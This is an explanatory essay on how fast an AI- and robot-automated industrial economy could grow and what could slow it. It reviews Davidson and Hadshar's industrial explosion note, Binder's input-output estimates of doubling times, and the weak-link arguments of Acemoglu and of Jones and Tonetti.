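# Constraints that could slow an AI-driven industrial buildout: energy, materials, capital, regulation and diffusion lags

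## What an AI-driven industrial buildout is, and what could slow it

An AI-driven industrial buildout is a rapid expansion of factories, machines, power plants and other physical capacity in which artificial intelligence and robots do the work that people do now. Some researchers expect physical production to grow at an accelerating rate once machines can build more machines without human labour, which they call an industrial explosion. The name echoes "intelligence explosion", the older idea that AI systems might improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop.

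Growth researchers use "full automation" to mean that AI and robots can do every task that production requires. Their calculations assume this, but it has not happened. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes one of the most confident cases for very fast growth, yet he writes that current AI systems are not close to doing all the work people can do, and that the factories and machines for automated production do not yet exist. Even if they did, new plants would take time to build, and they would need managers who want them as well as electricity, copper, specialised parts, money and permits.

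### Why workers limit output today

A factory owner who doubles the number of machines does not double output unless there are workers to operate the new ones. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means machines, buildings and equipment. In a common textbook formula, output equals K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour and a is roughly one third. If labour stays fixed and capital doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. If capital doubles again, output is 59% above where it started, but four times as much equipment is wearing out. Eventually all investment goes to replacing old machines, and growth from adding capital stops.

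Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

Labour used to grow with output. Tom Davidson, in an earlier report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes a loop that ran for most of history, in which more output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas, and world growth sped up over some ten thousand years. The loop broke in the richer countries around 1880 because people there began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

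If machines could supply the labour, that would restore the feedback loop, because factories could make L as well as K. Doubling K and L together would double output, whatever the size of the economy, so steady reinvestment would sustain steady percentage growth without new inventions. Standard theory holds that a leading economy needs new ideas to keep growing, but as Binder points out, it assumes that labour cannot be manufactured.

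### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) sketch how an AI-driven industrial buildout might unfold. They call it a rough research note, published for feedback, and warn that they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. It is still the usual starting point for the subject, partly because so little else has been written about it.

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch the work, advise each person in real time, redesign the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects. This requires better AI but no better robots, so it could come early. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, rounded down from 12, the product of three guesses: more productive workers (2×), better-run firms (3×) and more manual workers, as office staff lose their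 jobs to AI and move into physical work (2×). They base the first factor on studies in which the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They base the second on firms two standard deviations above the mean, which produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as the average firm.

Multiplying these factors seems to overstate the gain. A firm is often productive because its workers are, so the first two factors probably overlap. The third faces the reverse of the limit described above, since twice as many workers produce twice as much only if they have twice as many machines, or if the existing machines stand idle half the time. However, a reader commenting on the forum version, *The industrial explosion*, argued that worker productivity has a fat-tailed distribution, with a few people many times better than the average. If so, AI direction could bring much larger gains.

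In the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories begin to make growth self-reinforcing. Davidson and Hadshar imagine machines across many factories making parts for one another, so that together they can reproduce the whole system even if no single robot can copy itself. They think many of the first robots might be humanoid, since existing equipment suits human bodies, but expect other designs to predominate later.

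The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can assemble a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the stock of machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. This is by far the most speculative part of the note, and the first decade of a buildout does not depend on it. In a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson renames the second and third stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

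### How long the first doubling might take

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long the stock of robots and similar machines would take to double (the doubling time) at the start of the second stage. Both assume today's physical technology, run by cheap and abundant AI.

One estimate compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both as billions, evidently a slip). If all that output took the form of new capital, manufacturing would need

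5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce a second set of itself. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making capital goods, so two years is somewhat optimistic. Against this, automated plants could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that superhuman AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and arrive at one year or less.

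The step from two years to one depends on the assumed quality of AI management, which is supported only by indirect evidence. The ratio is also crude. New machines can start work before the whole stock has doubled, which on its own would reduce 2.1 years to about 1.4 (0.69 × 2.1). But part of the output has to replace equipment that wears out, and manufacturers buy ore, power and buildings from other industries that have capital of their own.

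The second estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Suppose a robot works around the clock (3×) and AI directs it as well as a very good worker would direct himself (2×):

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 of work a year

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The $100,000 robot price is a round figure within a range of $30,000 to $150,000. Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, because today's price covers the use of an existing factory, whereas doubling the robot stock would eventually require new ones. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years but now have to recover it in one, that part of a robot's cost rises tenfold. Rushing construction would also raise costs, since a new factory now takes one or two years to build and a five-month doubling would leave only weeks. These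 corrections move the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing paid engineers and managers with cheap AI might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year or less.

They rightly give this second method less weight. It values a robot's work at the wage people earn while labour is scarce, and that wage would presumably fall once robots became plentiful. A short payback time shows that the first robots would be very profitable, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the whole stock could grow.

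The note is not quite consistent about the doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year", but the discussion of real-world conditions ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The estimates also assume that all output is reinvested in new capacity, which Davidson made clear only in the comments on *The industrial explosion*. People now reinvest about 20% and consume the rest. If that continued, he wrote, doublings would take five times as long.

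Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up, because producers learn as they produce. When robots become twice as easy to make, the same effort yields twice as many and the growth rate doubles. From cost records in other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before robots became twice as easy to make. If it doubled three times, their figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling took one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. However, they have no trustworthy cost data for robots, and they add that any type of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

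### Why factories would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to begin after AI capability has taken off, because cognitive tasks, especially AI research, are less varied than physical ones. Cognitive tasks also leave records that AI systems can learn from, such as documents and meeting notes, while data on physical work are expensive to collect. Entirely virtual work also isn't interrupted by things breaking or jamming.

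They also expect it to run more slowly. The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they guess that the efficiency of robots would double every one to four years. That comparison is fairly weak, since the range for robots includes the figure for chips. Their other reason seems stronger. A developer can train a capable AI system in months and then run millions of copies in parallel. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturers would need years to produce millions, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Unlike steel production, the software loop may not even need new hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating AI progress without any increase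 in physical inputs.

### Delay, slowdown and ceiling

A constraint can postpone the start of fast growth (a delay), lower the growth rate (a slowdown) or cap the final size (a ceiling). People who argue about bottlenecks often confuse these, though their effects differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that output would double every year without constraints. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

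| Years elapsed | No constraint | Two-year delay | Growth rate halved | Ceiling at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 100 |

After four years, the delayed and slowed economies have the same output. After ten, the delayed economy is eight times as large as the slowed one, because it stays two years behind while the slowed one falls further behind every year. The ceiling has no effect until nearly the seventh year.

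The same obstacle can cause a one-time delay or a slowdown in growth, depending on whether it recurs. A two-year wait for the first automated plant's permit is a delay if that permit sets a precedent for all the others. If each new plant needs its own two-year permit, the wait enters every round of reinvestment and lowers the growth rate. Binder treats slow adoption by firms as a small delay, because a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right if firms have to adjust only once, but slow adoption becomes a slowdown if each generation of machines calls for new training, contracts and insurance.

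The upper limits on an industrial buildout tend to be far above today's levels. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the final limit on Earth. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and each drew 100 watts, about 100 trillion of them could run. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been built by 2025, so reaching that number would take about thirty doublings.

### Few tasks or nearly all

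Most economists do not expect anything like this. For Open Philanthropy, Davidson reviewed experts' answers to a survey about growth to 2100. All of these experts thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year, although the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI. Davidson concluded that growth of the world economy above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

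The best-known low estimate specific to AI comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on those tasks. To take invented numbers, a 13% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy would produce a gain of 0.65%. Using existing estimates of which tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on them, Acemoglu finds that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He thinks even this may be too high.

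The result is small because both inputs are small. Binder objects that the calculation in effect holds AI at its 2023 capabilities for a decade. In his more technical series, beginning with *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he argues that forecasts of slow growth are implicitly forecasts that full automation will not happen. He grants that these forecasts may be right, but argues that they are then claims about technology rather than economics.

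That seems a fair description of the dispute, with two reservations. Acemoglu estimates productivity over a particular decade, while Binder calculates physical output after an event with no date, so both could be right. Automation can also be partial. The economists Jones and Tonetti model tasks as passing gradually from people to machines, and find that the tasks still hard to automate keep growth from exploding even as the others become cheap.

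Assuming machines can do everything, Binder also calculates that physical output would double about every year. The calculation uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Its agreement with Davidson and Hadshar's result lends both some support, but the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first of their two methods.

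## How fast an economy without human labour could grow

In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that physical output could double about every year. He asks how fast the existing stock of factories, machines and buildings could make more of itself if labour were free and people consumed nothing. He then adds costs and delays back one at a time.

### An economy with one industry

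A hypothetical economy has a single industry, whose product can serve as either material or machinery. Each year the industry makes $100 of the product and uses up $50 of it as material. It needs $70 of machinery, a tenth of which wears out every year, so $7 goes on replacements. That leaves $43 for additional machinery, so the stock grows at a rate of 43 ÷ 70, or about 0.61 a year.

In general, let a be the share of output that the industry uses up as inputs, b the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. If the industry reinvests everything else, it grows at

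g = (1 − a)/b − d

With a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and d = 0.1, this again gives 0.61. These values are only illustrative, but the resulting rate is close to Binder's. The rate compounds continuously, so output would be 1.84 times as large after a year and would double in 0.69 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.1 years.

The formula leaves out consumption and the shortage of workers. Davidson and Hadshar divide US manufacturing's capital by its value added. This ratio, b/(1 − a), is a cruder version of the formula because it leaves out d.

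The growth rate g is very sensitive to b. If the same machinery ran for twice as many hours, b would fall to 0.35 and g would rise to 1.33. Even if it also wore out twice as fast, g would be 1.23, still double the original rate.

### An economy with 398 industries

Real industries depend on one another. Steelworks need machinery and machinery makers need steel, so if machinery makers expanded faster than steelworks, they would eventually run short of steel. Steady growth therefore requires all industries to expand at the same rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest such rate, which economists call the maximum or von Neumann growth rate. Growing at that rate requires a particular mix of industries, because some mixes reproduce themselves faster than others.

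Binder takes his data from the input-output tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. He uses 398 industries and arranges the data in three grids of numbers, or matrices:

- A records materials and services. Its entry for steel and cars, for example, is the dollars of steel that carmakers use up per dollar of cars.
- B records capital, meaning the dollars of each type of equipment or building that an industry must own per dollar of its yearly output.
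- D records replacement, meaning the dollars of each type of capital that an industry must buy every year, per dollar of output, to make up for wear.

If v is the list of every industry's output, and all output goes into materials, replacements or new capacity, then

v = Av + Dv + gBv

With one industry, D is d × b, and the equation rearranges into the formula above. With 398 industries, it becomes 398 equations, one for each product, and the mix v and rate g must satisfy all of them at once. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to matrices without negative entries, only one solution makes physical sense, with no industry producing a negative amount. The g in that solution is the maximum growth rate.

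The figures for materials come directly from the tables, but those for capital are rougher. US statistics divide equipment and structures among only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assumes that each detailed industry uses as much capital per dollar of output as the broad industry it belongs to. He splits that capital into some 60 types of asset, such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses, and matches each type with the industry that makes it. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms rely on, raising total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

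In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction makes up 19.5%, compared with 4.7%. An economy would take years to change that much, so it could approach the maximum growth rate over time but could not start there. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder distinguishes how fast today's stock of equipment could grow from how fast growth could be with today's technology once the stock suits fast growth. The first part of the series calculates only the second rate.

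### What the calculation gives

Utilisation, or how fully equipment is used, makes a large difference to growth, as it does with one industry. The table shows annual growth rates with all output reinvested.

| How fully equipment runs | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
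| Round the clock, with realistic downtime ("emergency") | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

With free labour, the doubling time falls from 1.1 years in the top row to six months in the bottom row. The emergency figures draw on a Census Bureau survey of how much US plants could produce in a wartime-style mobilisation. The bottom row is not quite achievable, because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out, but Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows.

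These rates assume that machines wear out at the same speed however heavily they are used. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by roughly 0.025 in the emergency case and by 0.09 if equipment ran every hour of the week. Neither reduction matters much. Recorded depreciation also includes equipment that firms retire because something better has appeared. This would not happen if technology stood still, so including it makes the estimated growth rates too low.

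Binder prices the labour by assuming that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, each costing $70,000 a year. The robot therefore costs roughly ten cents for each dollar of yearly labour it replaces. For the AI, he uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, would then replace about 130 people, which adds another five cents per dollar of yearly labour.

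The one-industry formula shows why the growth rate changes little. If wages had been 30% of output, replacing the workers would require extra capital worth 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 of yearly output, which would raise b from 0.7 to 0.745 and lower g from 0.61 to 0.57. At ten times the cost, b would be 1.15 and g about 0.33. Both results are close to those of the full calculation.

The tenfold case is a demanding test for robots, because $300,000 is roughly what humanoid robots cost at today's small production volumes. It is a weaker test for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude and the true requirement could be more than ten times the central figure. At a hundred times that figure, replacing one dollar of yearly labour would take about five dollars of data-centre capital, and growth would be far slower. Binder accepts in the comments that costs a thousand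 times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall quickly.

### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries to check whether the United States was unusual. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that inflate measured output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. Growth rates for the other 16 countries average 0.54 a year, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The US rate is also 0.54, which is lower than the 0.61 in the main calculation because the international tables have only 45 industries and average fast-reproducing ones together with slow ones.

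So the result is not peculiar to American industry, but it varies quite a lot between countries. Germany's doubling time of 1.8 years is nearly twice France's, although their factories use much the same technology. Much of the gap probably reflects how the two countries measure capital. An uncertainty of a few tenths in the growth rate seems reasonable even before questioning the assumptions. The check also leaves out China, for which Binder could not find reliable data. He expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour and less equipment.

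### From free labour to a more realistic rate

Binder then applies further adjustments in sequence. At emergency utilisation they reduce the growth rate by more than half.

| Adjustment added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
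| Equipment takes one month to enter service and structures six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The claim of a doubling "about every year" therefore describes an economy that consumes almost nothing. Consumption accounts for half the total reduction, more than the three physical adjustments before it. The extraction step may also be too small. Binder means it to cover replacing fossil fuels, but his separate results for fully electrified economies are mostly lower.

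He calls the rate, which is not a forecast, both a maximum and a conservative lower bound. It is the maximum for an economy that keeps today's production methods, because any consumption, or any other mix of industries, would slow growth. Faster growth might be possible if those methods improved, so the rate is also a lower bound.

### Changing the production methods

Firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder estimates that in an automated economy, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, while tying up capital would be very costly because it could otherwise double within a year or so. He therefore considers the methods of 2017 a poor fit for a robot economy. In the third part of his series, he estimates what would change if producers redesigned their methods without inventing anything fundamentally new.

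He starts from a rate of 0.68 a year, which accounts for construction delays and the cost of robots and computing. It is higher than the 0.59 above because it leaves out costlier extraction and assumes that permits take no time and that builders match the fastest projects on record.

Binder is most confident in the change that removes whatever exists only because humans do the work. A mine would no longer buy lunches or run a payroll department, and an excavator would not need a cab. Offices are by far the largest item. Removing all this raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

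Better management adds less than one might expect. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread to things that AI could plausibly supply, such as good management and research. He then assumes that half of that gain comes from saving labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The data on existing plants give little support for so large a factor, although Davidson and Hadshar have superhuman managers in mind, while Binder only considers raising ordinary plants towards the best existing ones.

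Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a thirty-year machine, so the machine's output would be tiny relative to the economy for nearly all of that time. It would be better to build a flimsier machine with less material. On Binder's more aggressive assumptions, this change alone would raise the rate from 0.68 to nearly 0.85. However, the limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Binder says they are not based on measurements.

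Producers could also use more labour and less equipment for the same output. Economists have measured how readily factories do this when wages change slightly, and Binder extends their findings to a fall of more than 90% in labour costs. He warns against taking the results too seriously. With all four changes together, the rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

Returning to older production methods could also allow faster growth. Binder applied the calculation to historical US tables and found that the maximum growth rate had more than halved since 1947. Over seventy years, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per unit of output. In his example, a 1947 steel mill might employ fifty people and a 2017 mill five, but the older mill uses less machinery per tonne. If robots could do the work of those fifty people, the older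 design would reproduce itself faster.

Binder therefore let each of up to 97 comparable industries use the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. If he includes only goods he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removes what exists for human workers, the rate is 1.12. If he includes all 97 industries and adds better management and shorter-lived equipment, the rate is between 1.69 and 1.84. The comparisons become less reliable as he includes more industries, because for many goods he must use sales adjusted for inflation.

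Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling times of about four to eight months. The lower end has reasonable support, while the upper end depends on several uncertain gains adding up. The range assumes full reinvestment, so consumption would reduce it, as before. Binder has not recalculated the effects of resource depletion for the new methods.

### Weaknesses of the method

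Input-output analysis has a respectable record. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but his projection covered five years in an economy that still ran on human labour, whereas Binder applies the method to an economy in which machinery's share of output is sixteen times as large as it is now.

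The tables record dollars, whereas growth depends on tonnes of steel and hours of machine time, but using prices does not in itself distort the result. If steel cost twice as much, the tables would show twice as many dollars of steel in every car, but also twice as many dollars of steel leaving the mills, and g would be the same. The calculation is less reliable when one industry makes several products that cannot replace one another, because it assumes that the industry can expand them all together, even if one depends on a machine that very few firms can build. A reader raised advanced computer chips as an example. Binder was sceptical that they would hold back growth, but acknowledged that such a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry.

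The comparison between 45 and 398 industries suggests that finer tables tend to give faster growth, because the modelled economy can shift towards the products that need the least capital. A finer table could also reveal a bottleneck that a coarser one hides, which would lower the growth estimate. It is hard to say which effect would be larger in a table with thousands of products, and no such table exists.

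The tables also fix the proportions of inputs, so a product always needs the same amount of copper, however scarce copper becomes. On its own, this makes the estimate too low, because real firms would use aluminium where they could. But fixed proportions also mean that the millionth factory is as easy to build as the first. That seems plausible enough for most manufacturing, since a firm can copy a plant that works. It is clearly wrong for mining, which has to move to poorer deposits, so Binder adjusts for extraction separately.

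He treats each country as if it did not trade with others, which is accurate for the world as a whole. For the United States, he includes goods that are now imported but assumes that Americans could make them with American methods. A country that tried to grow on its own would first have to build the industries it lacked. That would probably delay its growth by some years, but would lower the long-run rate only if the country made those goods less efficiently.

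The age of the data matters less. The 2017 tables are the most recent detailed set because the Census Bureau collects the data only every five years and the tables then take years to assemble. If the decline since 1947 has continued at the same average pace, today's methods would give a rate perhaps a tenth lower.

Other researchers do not seem to have published an independent recalculation. Binder says that he wrote the technical appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his treatment of robots and computing, which moderately reduced the growth rates. The basic result probably does not depend on such details, since a one-industry formula with sensible numbers gives nearly the same answer. The second digit of any of these rates is less reliable than the basic result.

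### Possible and likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, remarks that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. Grilo doesn't argue for this point, but it is correct. The matrices describe what factories need, so even a correct calculation from them can't show whether anyone will develop AI that can run the factories, or whether the owners would reinvest what the factories made. Someone who thought full automation was 30% likely by some date, and sufficient reinvestment 50% likely after that, should give Binder's growth rate only a 15% chance of applying.

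Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against the view that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including those based on regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They concluded that none of the arguments decisively rules out such growth, and that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly cause it. But such growth could still be improbable, particularly if several obstacles act together.

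The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that people should doubt much higher growth rates are plausible, because advanced economies struggle to sustain even 3% a year. Binder would reply that all of those economies were short of workers, and this seems right for a fully automated economy. The historical record is better evidence about whether AI will fully automate the economy in the first place. Electricity and computers changed production enormously without removing the need for workers, so the claim that AI will remove it needs strong support.

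The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, which values goods at market prices. If machines made machines very cheaply, the number of machines could double every year while their total market value rose much more slowly. A forecast of modest GDP growth therefore does not directly contradict his result.

A reader of the series asked who would buy all this, since people want only so many cars. Others replied that states might build without limit in an arms race, or that rulers might want to remake the world to suit an ideology. The reader considered these rather special cases, and they do seem far from an ordinary investment boom. Since the fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery and buildings, it can grow without consumers wanting more every year, but only if owners keep choosing more capacity over anything else they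 could have.

Binder's rates depend mainly on fully automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, so it makes little difference whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Within those industries, however, automation must be complete, because the equations include no human labour and keep the proportions of inputs fixed. If steelmaking still needed people for one kind of repair, and nobody found a way around it, making a thousand times as much steel would require a thousand times as many of those people.

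## Why one slow input can hold back total output

A bakery with unlimited flour and one oven can bake only as much bread as the oven holds. Flour and ovens are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. Butter and oil are closer to substitutes, because a baker short of one can use the other. Economists measure how easily producers can swap inputs with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, producers cut their relative use of it by about σ%. An elasticity of zero means that producers must use inputs in fixed proportions, as in Binder's input-output calculation. Whenever σ is below one, a shortage of one input (the "weak link") keeps output finite even if every other input is unlimited.

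### The last 5% of tasks

The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With two inputs, X₁ and X₂, whose weights a₁ and a₂ add up to one, output is

Y = (a₁ × X₁^r + a₂ × X₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one, r is negative, so X₁^r shrinks towards zero as X₁ grows. An unlimited input therefore drops out of the formula, and the other input determines output.

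Suppose people do every task in an economy, with their work spread evenly across the tasks, and output is 1. Machines then do 95% of the tasks in unlimited amounts, while the other 5% still need people. Output becomes 0.05^(1/r). If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, output stays at 1, because the same people are still doing the same amount of the remaining work.

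This assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers, and output is 20 times as large.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if workers stay put | Output if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

Every figure in the table is an upper limit that better machines cannot raise. Some of these limits are so high that they would hardly matter. The differences between them come entirely from σ and from whether workers can move.

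### From cost disease to weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it ever did, while factory workers produce far more than they used to. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people want goods and live services in constant proportions, workers gradually move into services, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate of productivity growth in services.

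Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines take over tasks at an assumed pace, and neither people nor machines get better at any given task. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the 2019 paper's main conclusion is that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

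Jones and Tonetti model how fast automation happens as machines improve. In their model, production needs a fixed set of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between them. A machine can fully replace a person at any one task, and firms switch when the machine becomes cheaper. Research improves machines, so they take over more tasks, including research tasks. That raises output, which pays for more research. People also get better at each task, but only by 0.5% a year.

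The choice of 0.3 has some support. Studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper limits, because firms in those studies could also change which tasks they automated. They also note that the share of US private-sector income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. One would expect the share to fall if computers complement other inputs and have become very cheap. This is weaker evidence about AI, which might replace people at tasks where earlier computers could only assist them.

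With σ at 0.3, even extensive automation can have modest effects. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that a third of US GDP goes to people doing cognitive work. If machines did all that work with infinite productivity and the displaced office workers stayed idle, GDP would rise by only 18%. If those workers instead doubled the amount of labour in the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. That is still far below the tenfold increase that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI directing human workers, partly because they also assume large improvements in how people do physical work.

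### The growth paths

In the slower of their model's two versions, Jones and Tonetti assume machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap they estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The results look the same for 75 years whether or not machines ever take over the last few per cent of tasks.

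In the faster version, machines across the whole economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the result suggests only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

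The long-run outcome depends on how strongly automation feeds back into further automation. Where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the strength of the feedback is roughly

Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

Here h is the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of output, about 3%. If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating. In the slower version, x is 1.7% and Φ is just below one, so growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. In the faster version, x is 4% and Φ is about two.

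The slower version is so close to the threshold that its long-run result means little. Raising x from 1.7% to 2% would lift Φ to about 1.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the same economy above the threshold, with income in 2060 up by 19% instead of 13%. Growth over the next few decades is modest in both drafts, and this is the more useful finding.

It still rests on a shaky measurement of x. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, an approach they call "heroic". In its answers, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had proceeded half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The same measurement underlies their claim that US business would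 have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks that year.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, when firms would have every reason to focus on the bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks where AI has the least data, and automation keeps advancing. Coey would also add "digital workers" as an input that investment can multiply. He admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model, and he offers no growth figures of his own. Still, his objection seems sound, and it suggests that the growth paths in Jones and Tonetti's model are too slow if AI becomes as versatile as its developers hope.

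Jones and Tonetti's growth paths are also slower than Binder's for a reason unrelated to weak links. They hold investment at 20% of output throughout, while his maximum growth rate requires reinvesting everything. Growth also explodes in their model once machines can do everything, so the two sides agree more about complete automation than you would expect from their headline numbers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains won't come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

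### Work that growth needs and work it does not

A task can resist automation without holding back total output. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. His possible examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed as the economy grows, without the work becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics as examples.

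Restrepo assumes that computers, controlling machines where necessary, can eventually do any task with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that, under these assumptions, the economy will automate all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, the rest of the economy would outgrow them, and the value of their work would rise until it exceeded the cost of using machines instead. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may keep doing it indefinitely.

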